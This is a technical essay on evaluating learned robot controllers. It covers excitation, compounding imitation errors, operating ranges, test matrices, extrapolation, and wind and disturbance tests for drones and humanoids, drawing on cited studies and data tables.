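In the three-controller example, the signal needed to find k is the error itself, so the condition reduces to ∫ e² dτ ≥ α. In a perfect run the error is always zero, so the integral is zero and the log fits a gain of 3, 0 or −100 equally well.

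*Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) states that a signal made of sine waves at n different frequencies excites 2n directions. A single sine wave excites only two because, once a linear plant has settled, its response to that wave is described by just an amplitude and a delay.

The rule explains why extra laps of one figure-eight add so little. In a simple figure-eight, one coordinate follows a sine wave and the other follows a sine wave of twice the frequency, so each axis moves at one frequency throughout. Consider a slide that moves a load against a spring. The force it needs is

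F = m·a + c·v + s·x

where m is the mass, c the friction coefficient, s the spring stiffness, and a, v and x the acceleration, velocity and position. If x is a sine wave of angular frequency ω, then a = −ω²·x and

F = (s − m·ω²)·x + c·v

The laps determine c and the combination s − m·ω², but not m and s separately. At 2 radians per second, a 2 kg load on a 10 N/m spring gives 10 − 2 × 4 = 2 N/m. A 3 kg load on a 14 N/m spring also gives 14 − 3 × 4 = 2 N/m, so both need the same force at every moment of every lap. If the slide moves twice as fast, the values become −22 and −34 N/m, and the forces differ. A feedforward network fitted to a thousand slow laps has no data to distinguish the two cases, but one lap at the higher speed would provide it. On a real drone, coupling between axes and the moments after take-off add some variety to the data, so counting two directions per axis is a simplification.

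Extra laps measure repeatability. In Chen and Wen's experiment, a Baxter robot arm twice followed a sinusoidal joint path under the same controller. Over the first 25 seconds, the combined error of its seven joints was 2.14 in one run and 2.38 in the other, a difference of 11%. Chen and Wen then attached a load of about 0.6 kg, and over the next 25 seconds the errors rose to 3.75 and 3.49, increases of 75% and 47%. Laps run back to back are rarely independent. Even so, more unloaded laps would have given a better estimate of the variation between unloaded runs, but they could not have predicted the effect of the load.

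Linear theory also describes exactly what one experiment leaves undetermined. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (Ulusarslan, Kilbertus and Schneider, 2026) considers plants of the form dx/dt = A·x + B·u with exact measurements. It shows that a run always stays within the "visible subspace". This is the smallest set of directions that contains the starting state and the direct effects of the commands, and that the plant's own motion cannot carry the state out of. All models that fit a sufficiently rich run agree within this subspace but can differ arbitrarily outside it. If the plant has n state variables and the visible subspace has j dimensions, n(n − j) numbers remain undetermined, which is 48 for twelve variables and eight visible dimensions. Fitting software usually returns one of the possible models without indicating that others exist.

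Ulusarslan and colleagues also prove that one rich run shows everything an engineer could learn from any run with the same starting state. To learn more about such a plant, the engineer has to start it from a different state. The error of a closed loop with no disturbance is an extreme case, because if it starts at zero, its visible subspace is a single point.

A probing signal can make a test richer without a more elaborate path. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) proves that when a loop's reference is constant, as when a drone hovers, adding a sufficiently rich probing signal is enough to identify a linear model of the plant and its noise. Such signals tend to be weak because, as the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) notes, engineers often have to identify a plant during normal operation, which permits very little extra excitation. Noise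 therefore makes up much of the data. The textbook also shows that a model of the wrong form fits best at the frequencies where the input was strongest. A model fitted to slow laps is therefore likely to be most accurate on slow laps.

Persistent excitation identifies only the parameters of a model whose form the engineer has already chosen. A probing signal with twenty frequencies that kept the error under 2 cm would determine a gain of 3 very precisely for both A and C. To find the change at 5 cm, the test needs larger errors as well as more frequencies.

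### Small errors that compound

An example on paper cannot show that training produces controllers resembling B. Experiments with imitation learning provide better evidence. The student network's commands affect the next state on the robot, but not in a recording of an expert. A slightly wrong command moves the robot to a state just outside the recordings, where the next command may be worse. At 50 commands per second, controller B multiplies the error by only about 1.02 at each step, but after 350 steps, or 7 seconds, the error is about 1,100 times larger.

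In *How do Transformers Perform Low-Level Control In-Context?*, Smith, Andrews and colleagues (2026) trained a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to control simulated cart-poles. A cart-pole is a pole hinged to a cart, and the controller has to swing the pole up and balance it by pushing the cart sideways. The masses and the pole's length varied between systems. The network received only a short record of the system moving without any push, not the masses or length. It learned by imitating an expert controller computed from the true values.

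In the main version of the training data, random disturbances acted on the system while the expert balanced the pole, so the recordings contained many small corrections. After 50 steps (1.25 seconds) of unforced motion, the network trained on this data stabilised 86% of systems whose masses and lengths came from the same ranges as in training. When Smith and colleagues trained a network on expert runs without the disturbances, it stabilised only 5%. A fixed conventional controller, designed for the average cart and pole and used without adjusting for each system, stabilised 78%.

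These figures come from simulation and concern training data rather than tests, but they also matter for testing. The clean runs showed an expert balancing the pole almost without error, so they gave the network too few examples of how to recover. A reviewer who had only those runs would have equally little evidence about recovery.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Dynamics Learning for Symmetrical Legged Robots*, compared two inverse-dynamics networks on a simulated climbing robot with four legs and magnetic feet. Each network computed joint torques from the robot's present and desired motion. One had a standard layered structure, and the other had the symmetry of the legs built in. Both reproduced the recorded torques closely, with similarly small training losses. When each network controlled the robot alone, the standard one stopped tracking the reference within 50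 milliseconds, but after 10 seconds the symmetric one was still tracking it well.

Lee and colleagues also ran the standard network with a weak PD correction and concluded that it had failed for lack of robustness. The comparison is a single demonstration, but it shows that a small loss on recorded data may imply little about closed-loop behaviour. The problem was partly visible in other tests. The symmetric designs predicted torques much more accurately for a six-legged version of the robot on slopes and in orientations absent from training.

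Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can compound severely whatever the training method. They construct pairs of plants, each with its own expert, that a learner cannot tell apart using the recorded runs. Each expert stabilises its own plant but would destabilise the other. Any learned controller therefore does badly on one of the two plants, where its error in operation exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

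For plants that settle by themselves, this result applies to smooth, deterministic policies, and more complex ones can avoid the problem. If the plant can be unstable, no algorithm or type of policy that learns only from expert runs avoids the problem in the worst case. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations of a plant that settles by itself, the imitating policies eventually did worse than sending no command. These are worst cases, and many real tasks are easier. The proofs also show that plain imitation works if the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out around the path.

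Spreading the data does not require visiting every state. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add random noise to the commands the robot carries out but record the commands the expert intended. They prove that a mixture of noisy and clean runs prevents errors from compounding exponentially, even when the noise is not persistently exciting. A policy's mistakes enter through the commands, just as the noise does, so the noise moves the robot furthest in the directions where mistakes would grow fastest. In simulated running tasks, adding noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly ask the expert for corrections.

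The same reasoning supports adding small command noise during a test. The noise would quickly expose B but not C. The proof assumes that the policy and the plant are smooth, so behaviour close to the path predicts behaviour a little further away, and C breaks this assumption at 5 cm.

### When a few seconds are enough

The case against short recordings can be overstated. In *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained walking policies for a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, from at most two 5-second recordings per task. On the same data, they compared ordinary imitation with their own method, which adds a term that compares neighbouring states so that differences between states lead to appropriate differences between commands. In effect, their method matches the expert's corrections as well as its commands.

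Both methods quickly reached similar errors on the recorded commands. The policy trained by ordinary imitation failed to make the real robot walk, while the other method produced stable forward and sideways walking. A policy trained on backward walking over a flat indoor floor also worked on grass. The recordings must therefore have contained useful information about corrections that matching commands one by one did not extract. This also qualifies the lesson of the cart-pole study, because a network can fail to learn from a recording even when the information is there.

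Walking is a favourable case. The robot passes through nearly the same states at every step, with small variations, and four legs tolerate small mistakes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give a formula for how many samples are needed near one of these recurring states to learn the local feedback law:

N ≥ constant × (p + log(1/δ)) / (λ₀·ε²)

Here p is the number of gains to estimate, ε the allowed error in the correction and δ the accepted probability of exceeding that error. The number λ₀ is a lower bound on the samples' mean squared deviation in the direction where they vary least. If the deviations become ten times larger, λ₀ rises a hundredfold and the required number of samples falls by a factor of 100. If the robot never deviates in some direction, λ₀ is zero and no number of laps is enough. The formula also applies only in a small neighbourhood where the feedback law is roughly linear, so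 it does not protect against C.

### What one trajectory does show

A successful run on hardware shows that the robot can perform this motion at this speed. It also shows that the motors are strong enough, the network computes its commands in time, and the sim-to-real gap is tolerable in the states that the run visited. For a new machine or an unusually fast manoeuvre, that may be the most important result of the project. A path with sharp turns and a wide range of speeds also covers more states than a gentle loop of the same length.

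The run also tests whether the parts of the system work together. Units, coordinate frames, sensor timing and command signs all have to be right, and many mistakes in them show up within seconds. If a programmer reversed the sign of controller A's feedback, the error would follow de/dt = 4e, and a 1 mm offset would reach 1 m in 1.7 seconds. A steady one-minute run on a physical robot rules out this mistake and any other instability that grows as quickly near the path.

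Repeated laps show whether the result was luck. They also indicate how large a difference between two controllers must be to exceed the variation between runs. If identical runs differ by 11%, as on the Baxter arm, a 5% improvement measured with one run of each controller does not show that one is better.

A failed run can settle more than a successful one. One failure within a controller's operating range disproves the claim that it tracks every path in that range, provided that the robot was in its stated condition and the measuring system was not at fault. If controller C diverges after a 6 cm push that its operating range includes, the log of that run is enough to reject the claim, even after a hundred undisturbed laps.

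## Choosing the operating range and the test trajectories

A controller's operating range is the set of references, starting states, robot properties and disturbances for which people may rely on it. If the range stops at 3 m/s, a crash at 6 m/s is useful information but does not contradict the claim that the controller works within its range. Engineers should write down the range before testing whether the controller generalises, because afterwards it is easy to narrow it to exclude the failures.

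### Writing the range as intervals

Each entry in the operating range needs a quantity and its limits, because a phrase such as "agile flight" doesn't specify a limit to test. For example, consider a 1 kg quadrotor whose motors can together lift twice its weight. Its controller was trained on circles and random smooth curves, and its engineers want to use it on any smooth path.

| Quantity | Claimed range | Covered in training |
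|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0–2.5 m/s | 0–3 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0–6 m/s² | 0–7 m/s² |
| Frequency of motion on each axis | 0–0.5 Hz | 0–0.6 Hz |
| Starting offset and tilt | up to 0.5 m and 30° | up to 0.6 m and 45° |
| Mass | 1.0–1.15 kg | 0.9–1.2 kg |
| Maximum thrust, low to full battery | 18–19.6 N | 17–21 N |

The limits on speed, frequency and acceleration constrain one another. A sinusoidal motion with peak speed v and frequency f has a peak acceleration of 2πf·v. At the speed and frequency limits of 2.5 m/s and 0.5 Hz, that is 7.9 m/s², which exceeds the 6 m/s² acceleration limit, so no sinusoidal test can reach both limits at once.

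The right-hand column should come from logs of the training runs rather than from the settings file. The settings may allow starts at 45° of tilt, but if the simulated drone crashed almost immediately in those runs, the controller was trained very little on recovering from that angle.

Eschmann and colleagues trained RAPTOR, a small network for flying many different quadrotors, on 1,000 simulated drones with masses from 0.02 to 5 kg and thrust-to-weight ratios (greatest thrust divided by weight) from 1.5 to 5. Runs started with up to 90° of tilt. In half of them the reference stood still, and in the other half it followed a fairly slow random curve. They point out that this random process produces no sudden steps and almost never a repeating path, so a figure-eight is a new kind of motion for the network. They describe the training range in detail but list the thrust-to-weight ratio for only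 four of the ten real drones they flew, so readers cannot check whether the other six were inside that range.

Engineers can also build part of the operating range into the controller. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a soft robotic fish using a simplified model of the water, fitted only for a certain band of tail-beat frequencies. The network sets the frequency and shape of a rhythmic stroke, and a hard ceiling keeps the frequency inside that band. Training covered targets up to 120° either side of straight ahead, and they count targets beyond that as out of range. The ceiling removes the need to test faster strokes, but it does not guarantee success within the band. In a pool, the fish came within 5 cm of 11 of 22 stationary targets.

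### Holding out whole families of motion

Setting aside random clips from the training collection is the easiest way to get test motions, but the controller may have trained on near copies of those clips. Two clips of one person walking on the same afternoon can be nearly identical, and some collections contain a mirror image of every clip. A stricter test keeps a whole category out of training, such as every figure-eight, every jump, every recording of one person, or every version of one robot.

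*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* shows the limits of the easier method. The researchers split 12,175 motions into 11,151 for training and 1,024 for testing before comparing controllers, so they could not favour one by their choice of clips. Test and training motions may still come from the same recording projects and the same people. In simulation, all nine controllers completed all 1,024 test motions without falling, so the success rate could not be used to rank them. Yet the controller without a record of past measurements had 38–50% larger errors in the position and orientation of the robot's base than the standard version.

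Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Myodyssey*, split their data by person and kept each mirrored motion in the same set as the original. Their controller drives a simulated human body with 354 muscles rather than a robot, but it has the same task of following recorded human motion. Mirrored motions make up about half of the 182 hours of training data, so a random split would have put mirrored copies of many training clips into the test set.

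Test trajectories can differ from the training trajectories much more than this. Hartmann, Stranghöner and Neumann (2025) studied magnetic levitation for factories and trained a network to keep a 155 mm square plate floating above an array of coils. The network takes readings from 50 magnetic sensors and sets the coil currents 4,000 times a second. It learned by imitating the manufacturer's controller on 10,000 lift-offs of 1.5 seconds each. In every lift-off the plate rose to a random height and hovered, while repeated small shifts and jumps in the reference made the manufacturer's controller correct the plate's position.

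No training run contained a smooth curved path. The tests included a circle with a radius of 0.1 mm, a sine wave on each axis in turn at frequencies from 0.1 to 25.6 Hz, and one random path that moved all six axes together (three positions and three rotations). The network kept control throughout. On the random path, the RMSE on three of the axes was:

| Controller | Sideways (x) | Height | Yaw |
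|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's | 0.107 mm | 0.012 mm | 0.020° |
| Network | 0.077 mm | 0.091 mm | 0.134° |
| Network with correction | 0.069 mm | 0.021 mm | 0.035° |

The correction is a second small network that shifts the reference to cancel the first network's systematic errors. Without it, the network's height error was more than seven times that of the manufacturer's controller. The network's ability to control the robot carried over to the new family of motion much better than its accuracy did, although a single random path is weak evidence for either.

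Hartmann and colleagues also applied 100 sudden jumps of up to 0.8 mm or 0.8° per axis. The training runs contained jumps of up to the same size, so this part of the test checks how the controller handles jumps like those in training.

Only one of three versions of the network, each trained with a different strength of penalty on large weights, consistently followed unseen paths without losing control. Generalisation can therefore be fragile. Any path used to select a version has become part of the tuning, so the reported error should come from paths not used in training or selection.

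### Raising the speed in steps

Speed is a convenient quantity to step up. Playing a path s times as fast multiplies every speed by s and every acceleration by s², so the engineer knows in advance what each step demands. Consider a level figure-eight 2 m long and 1 m wide:

x = sin(ωt), y = 0.5·sin(2ωt), with ω = 2π / lap time

Its peak speed is 1.41ω and its peak acceleration is 2.125ω², in metres and seconds. To hold its height while accelerating sideways at a, a drone of mass m needs a thrust of m·√(g² + a²). For the example drone with a full battery, this gives:

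| Lap time | Peak speed | Peak acceleration | Thrust needed, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.9 m/s | 0.8 m/s² | 50% |
| 5.5 s | 1.6 m/s | 2.8 m/s² | 52% |
| 4 s | 2.2 m/s | 5.2 m/s² | 57% |
| 3 s | 3.0 m/s | 9.3 m/s² | 69% |
| 2.5 s | 3.6 m/s | 13.4 m/s² | 85% |
| 2 s | 4.4 m/s | 21.0 m/s² | 118% |

The claimed range ends at the 4-second lap. The 3-second and 2.5-second laps test how far beyond that range the controller still works. The engineer raises the speed until the error exceeds the pass limit or the drone loses control, and reports both the last speed that passed and the first that failed. Reporting only the fastest successful lap doesn't show whether the next increase in speed would have made tracking slightly worse or caused a crash.

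In flight tests published in September 2025, Eschmann and colleagues flew ten real quadrotors, weighing from 32 g to 2.4 kg, with the same RAPTOR network. Each drone flew five consecutive laps of a figure-eight at two speeds. The RMSE averaged 0.11 m (range 0.07 to 0.19 m) with 10-second laps and 0.20 m (range 0.17 to 0.29 m) with 5.5-second laps.

The average error grew by a factor of 1.8 on the faster lap, which had 1.8 times the speed and 3.3 times the acceleration of the slower one. A drone that followed the path perfectly but with a fixed delay would show the same growth, so a delay may be the cause of the error. The network receives no information about the coming path, and Eschmann and colleagues suspect that this limits it on fast manoeuvres. Two speeds are too few to confirm the explanation, but a third would be easy to test.

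The group had earlier trained a network for just one of these drones, the Crazyflie. On the 5.5-second figure-eight, that network had an RMSE of 0.17 m, compared with 0.19 m for RAPTOR on the same type of drone. The gap is wider for horizontal position alone, at 0.15 m against 0.19 m. RAPTOR is slightly less accurate, but it can also fly nine other machines without retraining.

Eschmann and colleagues then raised the speed to 3–4 m/s. They flew the five lightest drones faster than the drones could track decently. The lightest remained stable but overshot so much that its figure-eight was barely recognisable. To avoid crashes, they did not push all the others to their limits, especially the larger ones. For the drones not pushed to their limits, the fastest lap flown is only a lower bound on what the controller can do.

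### References that the robot cannot follow

The 2-second lap in the last row of the table requires more thrust than the motors can produce, so no controller can fly it exactly. At constant height, a drone with thrust-to-weight ratio n can accelerate sideways at no more than g·√(n² − 1), which is 17 m/s² for n = 2. A path within this limit may still be impossible to fly, because the calculation ignores air drag and the time the drone needs to tilt.

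Such references still belong in the test, because planners, human operators and recorded motions produce them. On a square path flown at 1.5 m/s, for example, the reference velocity changes by √2 × 1.5 = 2.1 m/s instantly at each sharp corner. A drone that could tilt instantly and accelerate at 17 m/s² would need 0.12 seconds to make this change, and would cut the corner by 3.3 cm if it spread the turn evenly around it. A real drone also needs time to tilt by 60° and back. The pass criterion at a corner should therefore be that the drone stays in control and returns to within the normal limit in a stated time.

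References of this kind are common for humanoids. *OmniTrack* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2026) examined human motions that others had adapted to a robot's proportions. Parts of the robot's body sank into the ground in 20.3% of the LAFAN1 collection and 67.7% of the AMASS collection, and the robot floated above the ground in 2.5% and 3.3%. To repair these motions, Li and colleagues had a controller with full knowledge of the simulation follow each one, and recorded what the simulated robot did. The recorded motions obey the simulator's physics and the real robot's torque limits, and differ from the original poses by about 2 cm on average.

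Repaired references measure tracking skill more fairly, because they don't penalize a controller for staying above the floor when the raw motion goes below it. Tests on raw references are still needed if the robot will receive them in use. Error figures also depend on which version they are computed against. Li and colleagues train on the repaired motions but compute their main error figures against the originals.

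When a robot fails on a fast reference, the engineer has to find out whether the controller or the machine was at fault, starting with the log. If the error began to grow while every motor was well below its limit, a lack of thrust did not start the failure. If a motor was already at its limit, the cause may be the reference or a poor earlier command that left the robot needing too much force.

When a controller fails at a motion, a successful run by another controller on the same robot proves that the motion is possible. In *MimicX*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four controllers on twelve motions with a simulated Unitree G1. Two, including the general-purpose tracker SONIC, failed to complete a standing long jump. The other two completed it in every test run, so the simulated robot was capable of the jump and the failures were due to the controllers. None of the four completed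 the twelfth motion. The robot may be incapable of it, or all four controllers may share a weakness.

If no good rival exists, an optimiser with an exact model of the robot can serve as the second controller. Giving the original controller more information is also a useful check. For instance, if a preview of the path fixed RAPTOR's lag, the cause would be its inputs rather than the motors.

### A small test matrix

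The engineer could combine these ideas in twelve settings for the example quadrotor. "Standard" means a 1 kg drone with a full battery, and "weak" means a 1.15 kg drone with 18 N of thrust.

| Test | Reference | Start | Drone | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Circles of 1 m radius at 1.2 and 2.4 m/s | On the path | Standard | Has it learned the trained family? |
| B | Figure-eight, laps of 10, 5.5 and 4 s | On the path | Standard | Does it handle a new family? |
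| C | 3 m climb from rest to rest in 3 s | On the path | Standard | Does it handle another new family? |
| D | Figure-eight, 4 s | 0.5 m off, tilted 30° | Standard | Does it recover? |
| E | Figure-eight, 4 s | On the path | Weak | Does it tolerate the weakest drone in range? |
| F | Figure-eight, 4 s | 0.5 m off, tilted 30° | Weak | Does it cope with both at once? |
| G | Figure-eight, laps of 3 and 2.5 s | On the path | Standard | How much margin is there? |
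| H | Square at 1.5 m/s | On the path | Standard | Does it stay in control on an impossible path? |

A failure in any of tests A to F disproves the claimed range. Test G lies outside that range, and test H needs its own pass criterion. Comparing tests helps to locate a fault. For example, if the drone passes A at 2.4 m/s but fails B at the 4-second lap, the new path shape is the likely cause, because that lap is slower and has a lower peak acceleration.

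Most of the tests change one thing at a time, which keeps the matrix small and the results easy to interpret. Crossing all nine references with both starts and both drones would take 36 settings. The shorter list can miss faults that appear only when conditions are combined, so test F combines the hardest values. The 4-second lap needs 57% of the standard drone's thrust but 71% of the weak drone's, which leaves the weak drone much less thrust to correct a half-metre offset. Wind, slung loads and added delays need a separate matrix, and each setting needs repeated runs.

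### Interpolation and extrapolation

A test is interpolation if similar training cases surround it, and extrapolation if it lies beyond them. A test can be within the training range for each variable and still be extrapolation. Suppose the controller was trained on wide circles at 2.5 m/s with an acceleration of 1 m/s², and on tight circles at 1 m/s with an acceleration of 6 m/s². A path at 2.4 m/s and 5.8 m/s² is within both ranges, but the training data never combined high speed with high acceleration.

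An engineer can put a number on this by measuring the distance from the test case to the nearest training case:

d = smallest value, over all training cases, of √(((v − vᵢ)/0.5)² + ((a − aᵢ)/1.5)²)

Here v and a are the test's speed and acceleration, and vᵢ and aᵢ are those of training case i. Dividing by typical spreads, 0.5 m/s and 1.5 m/s², puts the two quantities on a common scale. The test path is 3.2 units from the wide circle and 2.8 from the tight one, so d = 2.8. If most training cases have a neighbour within 0.3 units, the test is extrapolation.

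The result depends on which quantities the engineer includes. One of the RAPTOR test drones, the x500, weighs at least 1.2 kg and measures 50 cm diagonally between motors. According to the published sampling formula, most training drones of that size weighed 4 to 5 kg, so the x500 was an outlier in its combination of mass and size. It still followed both figure-eights. A drone's motion depends less on mass and size themselves than on how strongly its motors can accelerate and turn it, and Eschmann and colleagues judge that the x500 was within the trained range on both of those measures.

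Thrust-to-weight ratio directly affects the motion. Eschmann and colleagues tested a network in simulation on a drone with a ratio of about 12, although training had covered ratios only up to 5. The network kept the drone under control and could follow fast paths, but with a large height error. When they capped the drone's thrust at a ratio of 5, tracking was excellent. The controller was therefore responsible for the error, since stronger motors cannot make a path physically harder to fly.

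RAPTOR's training equations suggest why height tracking got worse. With their thrust curve, hovering takes 80% of full motor speed at a thrust-to-weight ratio of 1.5 and 38% at a ratio of 5. At a ratio of 12, it takes 18%, a steady command that the network never had to hold in training.

The levitating plate also stayed stable outside its trained range but lost accuracy. Training covered yaw angles up to 4.8°, including the deliberate shifts. When Hartmann and colleagues commanded 8°, the plate turned to 12.8°. This would have passed a test that checked only for loss of control, although the 4.8° error was as large as the largest yaw angle in training.

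A controller can also start to extrapolate inside the outer limits, where training data are sparse. Yuan and Zhou plotted each test motion by pelvis speed and limb speed, over the density of the training data. With a limit of 0.5 m on the average error across the tracked body parts, the controller followed nearly every motion. With a limit of 0.15 m, the failures were concentrated among fast limb movements with little travel, such as dance steps, where training data were sparser.

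Their tests with boxes show a larger gap. After further training on terrain, the controller completed 94.7% of the motions that stepped onto and off a 50 cm box, but only 35.1% of the jumps onto, off or over boxes. Jumps made up 8% of the box clips in training, but jumping is also harder than stepping, so the lower completion rate could come from lack of practice, difficulty or both. Retraining with more jumps and repeating the test would separate the two causes.

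### How far held-out success can be trusted

Supporters of very broad training argue that it turns most real situations into interpolation. If the training set contains thousands of varied motions and robots, they reason, a new case will probably resemble several of them, and success on held-out cases directly estimates success in use. Yuan and Zhou's results fit this view. Under the 0.5 m limit, their controller followed 97.8% of the motions of eight new people and 96.9% of a sample of its own training motions.

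The argument against testing on held-out clips from the same sources is that they have things in common with the training clips that motions in real use will not, such as the performers, recording studio and adaptation software. High scores may then show only that the controller works well on motions from that collection.

Results from a separate collection of motions are hard to interpret because collections differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues' controller completed 96.1% of its training motions and 96.9% of the motions from a collection it had never seen, but only 84.8% of the more dynamic motions in its training data. The new motions were evidently easier on average, so the high score on them does not rule out a loss from unfamiliarity. Comparing seen and unseen motions of similar speed and type would be a better test for that loss.

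*MimicAll* separates new motions from new bodies. The researchers trained one controller on 4,096 simulated humanoids, which they made by varying the proportions, masses and motors of 16 robot families. They then tested it on 464 bodies with motions that they had kept out of training. One set of motions came from LAFAN1, which also supplied the training motions, and the other from a separate collection, 100STYLE. A run succeeded if the robot followed the motion for 30 seconds without losing it. One of the ten versions they trained gave these success rates:

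| Test bodies | 100STYLE | LAFAN1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 97.1% | 67.3% |
| New, known family, within the trained variation | 92.3% | 55.7% |
| New, known family, beyond the trained variation | 91.9% | 56.1% |
| New families | 2.5–6.1% | 0.5–0.9% |

Here too the separate collection was easier. The difference between the rows is much larger. New bodies from a known family lowered the controller's success rate by 5 to 12 percentage points, even when they varied beyond the training range, while on a new family it failed almost every time. The best of the ten versions reached only 28.2% on any group of new families. These results come from simulation, with one training run per version.

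In the same study, a controller trained only on the standard G1 completed all 15 test motions on that robot, but on 24 altered versions of the G1 it succeeded in only 42.9% of the 100STYLE runs, compared with 99.4% for the broadly trained controller. The broadly trained controller did worse on the standard G1, where it completed only five of the eight LAFAN1 motions, while the specialist completed all eight.

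Both arguments about held-out success can therefore hold for the same controller, depending on what will be new when people use it. For a fleet of G1 robots that differ slightly in mass and wear, the relevant test is the one on altered G1 bodies, and the broadly trained controller does well on it. For a newly designed humanoid, the relevant result is in the last row of the table.

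## Testing under disturbances and changed dynamics

A robot in use has to follow its reference when wind pushes it, when it carries a load, or when its motors and sensors perform worse than the model assumes. These conditions expose different weaknesses, so each needs its own test. The engineer introduces one condition at a time, increases its severity in steps to the limit of the operating range, and then continues past it until the controller fails or the test becomes unsafe.

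### Imposing each disturbance repeatably

Hitting a drone with a stick may show that it can recover, but a tester can't repeat the hit exactly to compare another controller. The table lists repeatable alternatives for the example quadrotor, which weighs 1 kg and produces up to 19.6 N of thrust.

| Departure | How to impose it | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steady force | Fans at constant speed or, in hover, a hanging weight that pulls through a long cord and pulley | 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 N |
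| Gust | Fans that follow a programmed speed | Peaks of 2, 4 and 6 m/s, lasting 0.5, 2 and 6 s |
| Impact | Padded 0.2 kg pendulum released from a measured height | 5, 20 and 45 cm |
| Added load | Weights fixed at a measured position | 50, 100 and 150 g, then more |
| Weak motors | Software cap on thrust | 96%, 92%, then 88% |
| Slow motors | Software filter on the motor commands | Extra time constants of 10, 20 and 40 ms |
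| Sensor bias | Offset added to a measurement in software | Tilt errors of 0.5°, 1° and 2° |
| Delay | Software buffer that holds back measurements or commands | 10, 20, 30 and 40 ms |

Applying a steady force F is a simple way to measure a controller's feedback. Under a PD law with position gain Kp, a drone of mass m settles F/(m·Kp) away from its target. With Kp at 10 s⁻², a force of 1 N moves the example drone by 10 cm and 2 N moves it by 20 cm. If the drone settles 10 cm away at 1 N but 35 cm away at 2 N under a learned controller, the controller's correction per centimeter of error weakens as the error grows.

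For gusts, Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, uses a standard shape from aircraft specifications:

w(t) = (w_max/2) · (1 − cos(2πt/T)), for t from 0 to T

The wind rises smoothly to w_max and falls back to zero. A 20 m gust moving at 8 m/s takes T = 20/8 = 2.5 seconds to pass.

For impacts, the pendulum's release height determines its speed. Released from 20 cm, it hits the 1 kg drone at √(2 × 9.81 × 0.2) ≈ 2 m/s. If it stops completely on impact, it changes the drone's velocity by 0.4 m/s. The other two heights give changes of 0.2 and 0.6 m/s.

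In every test, the log should cover the time before, during and after the disturbance. Besides tracking error, the engineer needs the recovery time, the remaining control margin and any failure. Recovery time depends on the definition of recovery. In *PACE*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) push a walking four-legged robot sideways. They measure recovery time from the end of the push to the start of the first 0.12-second interval in which the horizontal velocity error stays below 0.12 m/s and the turn-rate error below 0.12 rad/s. If the errors didn't have to stay low for the whole interval, a swaying robot would count as recovered whenever its error passed through zero.

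To assess control margin, Huang records the fraction of time the drone spends at its thrust limit. The log should also include the smallest amount of unused thrust at any moment.

The engineer has to set the failure rule before testing and match it to the test. Huang ends a run if the drone touches the ground, tilts by more than 60° or leaves a set volume. That rule suits a hover test. In a harsher test, Eschmann and colleagues struck a drone from below hard enough to tilt it by more than 90°, and RAPTOR recovered it. Huang's rule would have counted that run as a failure.

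### When wind changes the ranking

The 2022 Neural-Fly study by O'Connell and colleagues is a good example of a stepped wind test. They flew a 2.6 kg drone in front of a wall of 1,296 individually controlled fans. The controllers they compared shared the same basic structure but differed in how they estimated the forces missing from their models, such as wind. A conventional nonlinear controller used an integral term. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion (INDI) compared the measured acceleration with the acceleration expected from the thrust. L1 adaptive control also estimated the missing force directly, and Neural-Fly built its estimate from the outputs of its network.

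Each controller flew six laps of one figure-eight, 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at 6.28 seconds per lap. The RMS position errors were:

| Wind (m/s) | Integral term | L1 | INDI | Neural-Fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.9 cm | 4.6 cm | 7.3 cm | 3.2 cm |
| 4.2 | 10.7 cm | 5.8 cm | 6.4 cm | 4.0 cm |
| 8.5 | 16.3 cm | 12.1 cm | 8.5 cm | 5.8 cm |
| 12.1 | 23.9 cm | 22.7 cm | 10.7 cm | 9.4 cm |
| 8.5, varying by ±2.4 | 31.2 cm | 13.0 cm | 11.1 cm | 7.6 cm |

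In still air, L1 had a clear advantage over INDI, but in a 12.1 m/s wind its error was more than twice INDI's. An engineer who chose between the two from calm flights would have picked the worse controller for strong wind, and a test at 4.2 m/s would not have changed that choice. Different gains might change the wind speed at which INDI becomes more accurate than L1, but calm flights would not reveal that speed.

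Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every row, although its training data covered only constant winds up to 6.1 m/s. Its lead over INDI shrank from 4.1 cm in still air to 1.3 cm at 12.1 m/s. The network still helped at twice the highest wind speed in its training data, but these figures give little reason to expect Neural-Fly to keep its lead in stronger wind.

The last row shows why steady and changing winds need separate tests. The controller with the integral term had a larger error in the varying wind, which peaked at 10.9 m/s, than in a constant wind of 12.1 m/s. An integral term can cancel a constant force over time but lags behind a changing one. L1, however, had a much smaller error in the varying wind than in the strong constant one.

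All these figures come from a single path. The varying wind also had a cycle of 2π (about 6.28) seconds, the same as the lap time, so the drone met nearly the same wind at the same point on every lap. The six laps therefore repeated nearly the same combination of gusts and manoeuvres. A wind cycle of 4.5 seconds, for example, would have shifted the gusts along the path from lap to lap.

O'Connell and colleagues also flew the figure-eight outdoors in wind of up to 4.9 m/s. The mean error was 7.5 cm, compared with 3.7 cm indoors at 4.2 m/s. The outdoor drone used satellite positioning rather than motion-capture cameras, so the wind may not have caused the difference.

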